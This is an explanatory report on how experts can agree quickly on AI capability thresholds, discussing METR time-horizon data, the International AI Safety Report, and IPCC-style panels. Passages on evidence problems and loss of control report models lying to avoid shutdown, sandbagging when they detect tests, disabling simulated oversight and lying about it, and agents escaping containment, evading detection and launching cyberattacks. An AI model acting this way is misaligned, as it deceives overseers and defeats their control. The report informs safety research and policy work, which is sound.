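# Mechanisms for Fast Expert Consensus on AI Capability Thresholds

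## What experts must agree on, and why agreement comes slowly

AI developers and governments increasingly tie their decisions to what an AI system can do. A developer may promise tighter security once a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and a government may want to hold back a model that could break into a company's network without human help. Such promises work only if someone can establish that a model has reached the stated point. Specialists often disagree about that for months, while new models keep arriving. Since 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England and asked for a shared scientific assessment of AI, researchers and officials have tried to reach agreement sooner through synthesis reports, standing expert panels, joint studies by opponents, criteria written in advance, official rulings and repeated surveys of forecasters.

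A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that should trigger a response, such as stronger safeguards or a halt. A capability evaluation is a test meant to show what an AI system can do, including what it could do if someone misused it.

Parents with a stair gate also use a threshold and an evaluation. They decide to fit a taller gate once their toddler can climb the current one, which sets both a threshold and a response. Their evaluation is to put a favourite toy on the far side and watch. A child who stays put may be unable to climb, or may not want the toy. If the child gets over by standing on a box, the parents may disagree about whether that counts as climbing. They may also disagree about whether to fit the taller gate if it would be a nuisance to every adult in the house.

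### Three questions inside one dispute

An argument about whether a model has "crossed the line" usually mixes three questions: what the system did (the observation), whether that meets the threshold (the verdict), and what should follow (the response). Experts can agree on one of these without agreeing on the next.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running log of these measurements, lists a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 at a 50% success rate. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.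 Experts who accept all these results could still disagree about whether the model meets a threshold such as "can complete two-hour software tasks". One could say it does, because the model completes many such tasks without fail, and another could say it doesn't, because there are about as many that the model never completes. More data would not settle the disagreement, because the threshold's wording allows both readings.

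The same gap appeared in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements to work that calls for judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. The staff still found none of the designs good enough to use. Either the bar is too low or usefulness is a separate standard, and experts cannot tell which from the scores.

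A larger disagreement is over which tasks should count. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the open question as how far progress on work that a computer can check carries over to work where success is harder to measure. Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it carries over badly. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, Naam put the horizon for real work at 80% success at roughly 16 and nine minutes, while extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, or around nine and six hours. METR itself gives Naam considerable support, warning that its tasks are "cleaner" than paid work, that agents do worse on messy ones, and that its horizons match what a newcomer without context could do. Much of Naam's complaint is with people who draw conclusions about research jobs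 from the chart.

Companies can also act before a dangerous capability is confirmed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models gave such help.

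Strong views about the policy response can in turn distort the argument over the facts. In November 2026 METR estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarized the result as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and within a few lines was discussing whether to stop the laboratories. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Readers then have a motive to attack or defend the estimate depending on whether they oppose or favour a halt. Asking experts for their estimates before discussing policy removes some of that pressure.

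### What "consensus" can mean

Unanimity is the strictest meaning of consensus. It gives every member a veto, so the group either talks for a long time or softens its wording until nobody objects.

Broad agreement requires less than unanimity. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a 40-member body that the UN General Assembly created, describes its *Preliminary Report* as a broad consensus and expects no member to endorse every point. One holdout cannot block such a text, but readers cannot tell whether a finding had forty supporters or thirty. Bengio and colleagues claim even less agreement, stating in a disclaimer that their synthesis does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual contributor.

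A supermajority rule specifies how many experts must agree. On a forty-member panel, a two-thirds rule requires 27, so the panel can reach agreement without as many as 13 members, whose reasons for not joining may matter more than their number.

When the answer is a quantity, a group can report its median (the middle answer) and the spread. Individual forecasters use the same format. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. A planner needs those outer figures, not just the median, to judge how surprising a result of 50 hours would be.

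The most modest kind of agreement is only about what evidence would settle the matter. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler (2026) notes that METR may have hired stronger people to time the harder tasks. The public data could not be used to test for this possible bias, so ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data that could. An optimist and a pessimist about AI could both accept that request immediately, without changing their minds about anything else.

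Any of these can produce a false consensus, an appearance of agreement that hides dissent. Suppose nine experts estimate the chance that a model could help a novice build a weapon. Four answer 5%, one answers 30% and four answer 60%. The median is 30%, which only one of them gave. An official who saw only the median would prepare for a moderate risk, even though four of the experts see almost no risk and four think it more likely than not. The split is more useful to report because it suggests that the two groups rely on different evidence or read the threshold differently, and someone could find out which.

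If ten experts all take their view of AI progress from one chart, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the chart itself. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in METR's human completion times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move METR's estimates of AI time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the ten experts relied on those estimates, they would all share the error.

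### The evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence, which may come too late. Bengio and colleagues write that early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI emphasizes the risk of waiting, since the evidence lags behind the technology.

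Experts can't begin to argue about a measurement until it is released, and even a simple one takes time. To estimate one model's time horizon, METR sets up the model with suitable tools, runs it six times on each task and reviews the results. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and people must check suspicious runs for cheating, so the process takes at least one to two weeks. METR also skips some models because it lacks the capacity to measure them.

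The UN panel's July 2026 report lists six problems that make the evidence weaker as well as slower.

One reason agreement comes slowly is that developers keep much of what they know private. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Outside evaluators with better access face limits on what they can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see confidential material but kept the right to redact it, and then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could speed up other developers. According to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.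 Outside experts might have helped them do so, but could not see the material.

Another problem is that a high score may reflect recall rather than skill if the answers to a public test end up in a model's training data. Evaluators keep their questions private to prevent this, but then other experts can't judge whether the questions were any good.

Tests also saturate, meaning models score so near the top that the test no longer separates a capable model from a better one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the panel reports that the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. METR's own tasks had this problem in the spring of 2026. Cotra cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR now marks anything above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable. Fox points out in *The METR Chart and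 Exponential AI Progress* that longer tasks, the obvious remedy, are increasingly expensive to build and check. METR added longer tasks in November, but most of the human completion times in the new set are estimated rather than measured.

The panel treats deception and awareness of being tested as separate problems, though they do the most damage together. Deception here means systematically misleading people about a system's knowledge, plans or capabilities. Researchers have observed models lying and cheating to avoid being shut down. A model that can also tell a test from ordinary use could deliberately score low, whether or not a person told it to. Bengio and colleagues report that models now make this distinction more often, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

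These problems distort scores in opposite directions, which does much to prolong disputes. A skeptic can cite memorization to dismiss a high score, and a worried expert can cite test awareness to dismiss a low one, so experts can reasonably discount nearly any result.

The last item on the list is agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Assessing an agent is harder than marking an answer to a question, because the agent's effects depend on which tools it has, what it encounters and how long it runs. The panel considers the methods for this underdeveloped. Several agents together can also miscoordinate, come into conflict or collude, which a test of one agent would not show.

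The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and points to three remedies: tests in live, changing environments, methods that examine a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release. Each has a drawback that affects consensus. Live environments are expensive and few organizations have paid for them, some of the internal methods need access that developers rarely give outsiders, and monitoring produces evidence only once people are using the model.

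### What delay costs

The growth of the time horizon gives a rough estimate of how outdated a slow procedure's findings will be. If the horizon doubles every T months, a figure that is L months old is too low by a factor of 2^(L/T). The UN panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months. Faisal gives 3.6 months for METR's November 2026 update.

| Age of the figure | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
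|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 1.05 times too low | 1.09 | 1.1 |
| Four months | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Six months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| One year | 3.3 | 8 | 10 |

METR's one or two weeks of testing cost almost nothing on this reckoning. An annual report is another matter.

The formula can also estimate how long it will take to reach a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 40 hours, a working week, and the last figure everyone accepts is 12 hours. Reaching 40 takes log₂(40/12), or about 1.7 doublings, which is seven months at the faster of the panel's two rates and twelve at the slower. Experts who need a year to agree on the 12-hour figure would finish at about the time the threshold is crossed at the slower rate, and about five months after it is crossed at the faster rate. The actual pace was close to this. METR added its estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and reported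 horizons of about a working week that November, although it had changed its set of tasks in between.

All of this assumes the trend holds. If progress slows, the formula overstates how stale an old figure is, and if it speeds up, the formula understates it. The trend also smooths over jumps from one model to the next. When Cotra made the 24-hour forecast in mid-January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. By early March it was about 12, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative, with ten months of the year to go. If a committee had stopped taking evidence in January and published in March, its figure would have been too low by a factor of 2.4, compared with the 1.4 predicted by a four-month doubling time.

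The doubling time depends partly on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. At the new rate, a year-old figure is too low by a factor of about 17, instead of about 10. But when ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human completion times in several ways, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, even where the horizons changed considerably. The delay factor depends only on the doubling time, so it is less uncertain than the horizon estimates it multiplies.

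The time a task takes humans does not measure how difficult it is for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold steps. A time horizon estimate that is too low by a factor of two can therefore reflect a small gap in ability at one point on the scale and a large one at another.

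### Five tests for a procedure

The United Nations University policy brief *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* recommends that bodies that state a scientific consensus be independent, adaptable and credible, and adds that AI requires faster reporting than traditional panels have managed. Five more specific tests apply to capability thresholds.

Speed is the time from the first observation to a published finding, and is better measured in doublings of the time horizon than in years. Treatment of dissent is whether readers can see who disagreed, about what, and why. Access to evidence is whether the experts saw the results themselves or a selection the developer made. Independence depends on who appoints the experts, who pays them, and who may edit what they write. Experts may have to give up some independence to get access. For example, METR got to see inside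 Anthropic by accepting Anthropic's right to redact, though it kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

The fifth test is whether a developer or a government has tied a decision to the experts' finding. Otherwise, nothing will change even if experts agree quickly, openly and on good evidence that a model has crossed a threshold.

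## The International AI Safety Report: one chair, many reviewers

The International AI Safety Report synthesizes existing research. Its contributors assess how far others' findings go and do not test models for the report themselves. In a conference session summarized in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), Stephen Clare, one of the report's two lead writers, described it as an evidence base in the style of the IPCC, the UN-backed climate panel. Both draw on a wide group of experts, more than 100 of them for the AI report's 2026 edition. But governments review and approve the summaries of the climate panel's reports, while a single chair has the final say over the AI report's text.

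### From Bletchley to a published text

In November 2023, 30 nations at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park agreed to build what the UK government calls a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding of frontier AI risks. The UK, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the work. Three months later, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the principles and procedures for this work. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and has final authority over the report's scope and content, down to the wording. Governments choose only the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which should meet at least twice to comment on drafts.

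For the 2026 edition, planning ran from February to July 2025, which left six or seven months for writing and review. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists two lead writers, three chapter leads and 28 other writers. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The team then sent a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, 24 senior advisers, and reviewers from 18 companies and about 30 civil society organizations. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of the panel. After this review, the writers, the leads and the chair went through the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate".

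Companies joined the process late. In the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) explained that the team had excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, and asked companies to submit evidence for the next edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed that edition, and OpenAI joined them for the 2026 edition. Reviewing a draft does not oblige a company to disclose anything, so its staff can correct a sentence about their own models without sharing unpublished test results.

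| Publication | Released | Time since the previous step | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Six months after Bletchley | General-purpose AI and its risks |
| First full report | January 2025 | Eight months | The same, with topics such as open-weight models added |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | Nine months | Capabilities and what they imply for risk |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Six weeks | Technical safeguards and risk management |
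| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | Ten weeks | Emerging risks only |

The first full report came out a few weeks later than the rules had planned and was already out of date. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, recounts that writing ended on 5 December 2024 and that OpenAI then announced test results for o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on hard tests of programming and reasoning. In a signed note at the front, Bengio described the results, admitted that one of them had seemed out of reach to many experts, Bengio included, and said that AI had gained capabilities since the report was written. A committee that had to agree on every line could hardly have added such a note in a few weeks.

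### When reviewers disagree

Suppose a draft includes the claim that current models can help a novice make a pathogen, and four members of the Expert Advisory Panel think the studies are too weak to support it. The secretariat, which runs the process from offices in the UK and Montreal, collects their comments. The chair and the secretariat then look for wording that the whole panel can accept. If the panel does not agree on any in its meetings, the chair decides. The four members later see a near-final version, and if they still object, they may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. They cannot block the claim or delay publication.

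Only panel members have this right. The writers and senior advisers share credit for the report, but the rules do not provide for notes from them. A government's nominee can therefore record an objection more easily than the specialist who drafted the chapter.

It is not entirely clear whether the rule still applies. The 2024 document limits its procedures to the two versions of the first report and calls for a review before any later report. There is little sign of such a review. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the web page that hosts the rules, was last updated in July 2025, and only the list of panel members changed. The page already mentioned the second report by then, and still gave dissenters the option of a note. The 2026 edition confirms that the chair has ultimate responsibility, but its account of the review process does not mention the notes. So the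 chair certainly still decides, and panel members can probably still add a note, though nobody seems to have formally renewed that option.

The interim report's "Differing views" appendix contains two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. In one, Seoighe found the report's tone too negative and worried that policymakers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. In the other, Seoighe wanted future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and to cover regulatory as well as technical remedies. Seoighe also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments, and called their absence a significant omission.

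Neither entry disputes a finding about what AI systems can do. The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no such appendix, although the rules also allow footnotes. The chair may have found wording that everyone could accept, or members with serious objections may have seen little point in a note. There is no prominent example of the procedure handling a dispute over a capability, the kind that matters most for thresholds.

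### How the design saves time, and what it costs

The process saves the most time by not requiring any government to approve the text. If 30 governments had bargained over each sentence, the interim report would have been very hard to finish within six months of the mandate. But a government that hasn't approved the text can also ignore the findings without contradicting itself. French and British ministers wrote forewords to the January 2025 edition, but neither promised any specific action if the experts found a dangerous capability.

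The ban on policy recommendations also saves time, because contributors who would never agree on regulation can still agree on a description of the evidence. Bengio notes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the interim report avoided recommendations "as requested". But this means the text does not answer the question a regulator has to answer. On loss of control, for instance, Bengio and colleagues write that it remains difficult to assess when a model would be likely enough to undermine control to justify mandatory safeguards. They describe developers' capability thresholds but do not say whether a particular model has crossed one.

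For 2026 the team also narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio explained that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the new UN scientific panel would cover broader concerns. The change reversed his 2024 promise that the next report would treat the environment in greater detail. The January 2025 edition had given the environment its own section, but the 2026 edition removed it. Governments that care most about the omitted subjects now have less reason to read the report, and Seoighe's request for more on human rights is now harder to meet.

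The disclaimer that the text need not represent any contributor's view makes it easier to recruit people who disagree. Sayash Kapoor, a member of the 2026 writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are Princeton computer scientists known for their skepticism about predictions of sudden, transformative AI. Members of the university's technology policy centre also contributed to the first report, according to Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, also senior advisers, have warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Because of the disclaimer, none of the four had to give up a position to take part, but readers also can't infer from the list of names that Narayanan accepts the passages on extinction or that Hinton finds them strong enough.

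### The missing American nominee

The United States had a seat on the panel from the beginning. In July 2025, the UK government's list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* still included Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Commerce Department. The 2026 edition does not name the United States among the nominating countries, though its list opens with "including" and may be incomplete. The total is 29 nations, one fewer than in 2025, and Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had commented on earlier versions and then declined to back the final one.

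The US government has not explained why, and the Commerce Department did not answer a reporter's question about it. A general retreat from international bodies seems likelier than an objection to the content. The country had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. In February, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the members of the UN's AI panel, who were approved 117 to two (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). A year earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025).

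The American decision did not delay the report or, as far as anyone has shown, change its text. If publication had required unanimous approval, the decision could have stopped it. The report does have less influence because the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has not accepted it as a common starting point. The United States also left no dissenting note explaining its disagreements to other governments.

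### Capabilities by 2030

The chapter on future capabilities had to suit both contributors who expect AI progress to level off and contributors who expect it to accelerate. Bengio and colleagues state that experts have little consensus on which course is most likely. Their firmest prediction is that if capabilities keep improving at the current rate, then by 2030 AI systems will complete well-scoped software tasks that take engineers several days. A skeptic can accept this prediction while doubting that the current rate will continue. Elsewhere, the text says that "some" expect current training methods to plateau, or data and energy to run short, while "others" expect AI to speed up AI research. The report explains why these groups disagree but doesn't say who or how many experts are in each.

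The writers illustrated the range with four scenarios for 2030 that they had developed with the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy economies.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human support | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can work with a computer and the web | Antibiotic discovery after its golden era |
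| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many month-long professional tasks | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

All four scenarios count as plausible and none has a probability, so an official can't tell from them whether to prepare mainly for a stall or for an acceleration. Bengio and colleagues go about as far toward advice as the rules permit by calling planning across several scenarios "essential".

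Measurements since February have made the lower end look less likely. METR's horizons had reached about a working week by November 2026, so even if progress stalled now, AI systems could do longer tasks than the first scenario describes for 2030, at least on METR's kind of task. The third scenario's task length, a working month, is only about two doublings away. AI systems would reach it in mid-2027 at METR's recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or in early 2028 at seven months per doubling. However, the third scenario also includes AI systems learning on the job and dealing with many different people, which METR's horizon does not measure.

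Expert forecasts supply some of the missing probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that AI would advance as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters (generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). When the question assumed AI systems that beat human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters' estimates rose to 18%. The text does not specify which forecasters, but they must be the superforecasters, since the experts had started at 20%.

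The rise to 18% is more informative than the original gap because it suggests that much of the superforecasters' doubt is about whether such AI researchers will exist in time, and less about what would follow if they did. Whether such systems will arrive is therefore a likely crux, a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger one. It gives the two groups something to look for, which phrases like "some expect" and "others think" do not.

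In another of the institute's forecasts, experts gave even odds that AI models would score 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics questions. Unlike a scenario called "plausible", this forecast can turn out to be plainly wrong.

### Loss of control

In the report, loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Bengio and colleagues describe the risk in terms both groups can accept, as one of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". They cite six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that such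 outcomes are implausible. These counts are the passage's closest indication of how opinion divides, but they don't show how many experts hold each view.

The passage is more useful where it breaks the risk into parts. A system would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gave it the opportunity. An expert who thinks the risk far-fetched can then say which part they doubt. Someone who trusts monitoring, for example, may accept that AI systems will become capable of deception and deny only that anyone would give them enough access to do harm.

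Careful definitions also let contributors agree that a model deceived its testers without settling whether it has intentions or experiences. The International AI Safety Report defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and likewise defines the other capabilities by what a system does and what effect that has.

The text is much less hedged about the present. Bengio and colleagues write that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks" and that long-term autonomous operation "is not yet feasible". They considered laboratory examples, including models that disabled simulated oversight when told to pursue a goal at all costs and then made false statements about it. They judged these behaviours rudimentary because the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

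Less than eight months later, Bengio described something much more serious in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He said that in recent months, agents from leading companies had escaped their individual containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and launched coordinated cyberattacks without human direction. He called the threat unprecedented.

The difference is partly due to new evidence, since the incidents were too recent for the February report to cover. But Bengio was also speaking only for himself in September, without 33 writers and an advisory panel to satisfy. Although the chair has final authority over the report's wording, the other contributors must be willing to put their names to it, which probably makes the report more cautious than he is. The report is the better guide to how far the experts agree, although it can't show what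 they thought of the latest incidents.

### The Key Updates

Bengio and the lead writers were the first to admit that a yearly report was too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced the first Key Update as a way to give policymakers timely evidence while keeping the report's standards. Bengio also called it a bridge to the next full edition in AAP's release, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

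The updates kept their outside advisers, so they seem to have saved time by covering less. In October, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and left safeguards for November. The Expert Advisory Panel still gave technical feedback. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) page also names four Australian contributors to the November update from civil society and industry.

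The October update gave policymakers evidence nine months after the first full report and 16 weeks before the second. If time horizons double every four months, 16 weeks is nearly one doubling, so a reader who waited for the full edition would have relied on figures about half as high as they should have been. The November update came only ten weeks before the full edition, but it covered risk management, where ten weeks matter less. Its main news was mixed. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* reports that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, while the effectiveness of those frameworks remained uncertain. In February, the full edition reported that 12 companies had published or updated frontier safety frameworks during 2025.

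No third update appears to have followed. The Australian department's page, revised in June 2026, still describes the November update as the second of two. The case for another update is stronger than it was in 2025, as the report's best-known figure shows.

### The half-hour claim after ten months

The February 2026 edition begins its list of developments by claiming that AI agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" here means with an 80% success rate. At a 50% success rate, the same measurements gave a task length of about two and a half hours.

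Most of METR's later headline figures are for 50% success, so they should be compared with the February figure of two and a half hours. That figure was already too low by a factor of two when it was published, because METR had measured five hours by mid-January. November's figure, a working week, was about 16 times as high, though the change in METR's tasks makes that ratio approximate.

If the fivefold gap between the two success rates has persisted, the half-hour task length at 80% success would have grown to about an hour by February and about eight hours by November. The extrapolations from METR's chart that Naam criticized give similar figures. Naam's estimates for real work are both under 20 minutes. By those estimates, half an hour was too generous, and the dispute over which tasks should count makes a bigger difference than the report's age does.

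The word "some" keeps the original sentence true in either case, since agents could reliably complete some half-hour tasks in February and still can. But by November, a policymaker who took half an hour to be the frontier would have been badly misled about the kind of task METR uses.

The projection attached to the figure was also too low, because Bengio and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months, the average since 2019. At that rate, half an hour would have become about an hour and a quarter by November. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was already about half as long, and it fell further just before the report came out. The average since 2019 is a defensible choice for a synthesis, because it is based on more data and is less sensitive to a few recent models.

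### Criticisms and replies

Some of the published criticism is about influence. In the lecture slides *2025 AI Safety Report*, Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, says the first full report was supposed to inform discussion at the Paris summit of February 2025 but didn't. The UK government's reply, in effect, is that the report was on the programme there. Presenting a report is weak evidence that anyone used it, and Vance's speech supports Knott. But the writers had no control over the summit's agenda, so the criticism applies more to the governments that commissioned the work without tying any decision to its findings.

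Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* presented the interim report mainly as evidence that experts were divided over current capabilities, future progress and extreme risks. Bengio would accept that description but not the implied criticism. The foreword to the interim report argues that dissecting differences prepares the way for informed policy, and the 2024 rules require reports to acknowledge where experts disagree and why. This is a good but incomplete reply, because phrases such as "some experts" only record that a disagreement exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional question shows what dissecting one can achieve.

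The 2026 edition partly addresses Seoighe's complaint about tone. It devotes a paragraph of its summary to the benefits of AI in health care, research and education, and explains that the focus on risk is deliberate. But narrowing the scope to emerging risks has left less room for anything else.

Another objection to the chair's power is that Bengio has strong public views about catastrophic risk and decides the final wording. He now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). If his judgment is biased, two of the main international assessments could share the bias. It is some reassurance that the February text is far milder than his September speech. Skeptics among the writers and advisers can also object in public if the text misrepresents the evidence. But these safeguards depend on the people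 involved. The 2024 rules contain no procedure for choosing a new chair or removing one, so a successor less willing to accommodate opponents would have the same authority over every sentence.

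## Expert panels modeled on the IPCC

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report, but they do not approve its text. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists write the reports and governments then go through the summary line by line. The IPCC was founded in 1988 and has 195 participating governments, according to United Nations University. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which began work in 2026, has a similar purpose to the IPCC but follows very little of its procedure.

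### From outline to approved summary

An IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting, where invited experts draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to go ahead with the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget, so they can dispute its contents before anyone has written a chapter. According to *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly account of the process, oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change.

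Governments and observer organizations nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected officers choose among the nominees. Under the rules in IPCC (2013), author teams should cover a range of scientific views and include at least one person from a developing country, and normally more. Authors may use unpublished material only if reviewers can see it and the team can justify including it.

The draft then goes through two reviews. Experts normally get eight weeks for the first, and governments and experts get at least eight weeks for the second. Two to four review editors per chapter, who had no part in writing it, check that the authors deal with the comments. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so an outsider can look up an objection and see why the authors rejected it.

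Governments approve only the summary for policymakers line by line. They "accept" the long chapters behind it without debating each sentence, agreeing that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced. For the synthesis report that closes a cycle, they approve a short summary and go through a longer text section by section, which takes five to seven working days. According to *IPCC Process*, an outline of the steps, authors adjust the science chapters before publication to reflect any changes governments approved in the summary.

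The IPCC's rules require authors to describe rival views that have significant scientific support, with the arguments for each. Governments must try to reach consensus, and one that still objects can ask to have its view recorded. In practice, delegates usually revise a sentence until nobody objects.

### Fixed terms for uncertainty

IPCC authors have to express uncertainty in set terms. They rate their confidence in a finding on five levels, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. When the evidence is strong enough to support a probability, they can add a likelihood term.

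| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The best-known example is the claim that people have caused most of the recent warming. The IPCC called it "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. In 2021 it gave no probability and said people had unequivocally warmed the climate. The set terms let readers follow how the scientists' confidence grew over 20 years.

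Because the ranges overlap, authors with different estimates can agree on a term. One who puts the chance at 70% and another who puts it at 97% can both accept "likely". But in the earlier example, most of the nine experts put the chance that a model could help a novice build a weapon at either 5% or 60%. No term includes both figures, so the experts would have to report low agreement.

A month-old AI model has hardly any published studies, so an honest author using the confidence scale would usually have to write "low confidence". An official could easily take "low confidence that the model can help build a weapon" to mean that the risk is low, when it only means that nobody knows yet.

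### What government approval gains and loses

Ministers can't easily dismiss a finding as one group's opinion after their delegation has approved it. UNU credits line-by-line approval with winning political support from all the participating governments, and describes the IPCC's assessments as the scientific foundation of the Paris Agreement. According to *Politics of Approval*, sentences from the approved summaries appear in ministers' speeches, news coverage and reports by governments and campaign groups.

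Expert effort alone does not guarantee that governments will accept an assessment. UNU gives the example of an international assessment of agricultural science that involved more than 400 experts between 2005 and 2008. It criticized industrial agriculture, and the United States, Canada and Australia rejected it.

One drawback of having governments approve IPCC summaries is that they can soften or leave out what embarrasses them. In 2014, for example, they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary on cutting emissions, although the charts stayed in the full report.

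Governments would be especially tempted to weaken a finding about a capability threshold. Suppose a draft summary said that a particular company's model could break into a well-defended network without human help. The company's home government would take part in approving the summary and would have a reason to prefer vaguer wording. Governments might agree on "Some models have shown significant cyber capabilities," but readers couldn't tell from that sentence whether any model had crossed a threshold.

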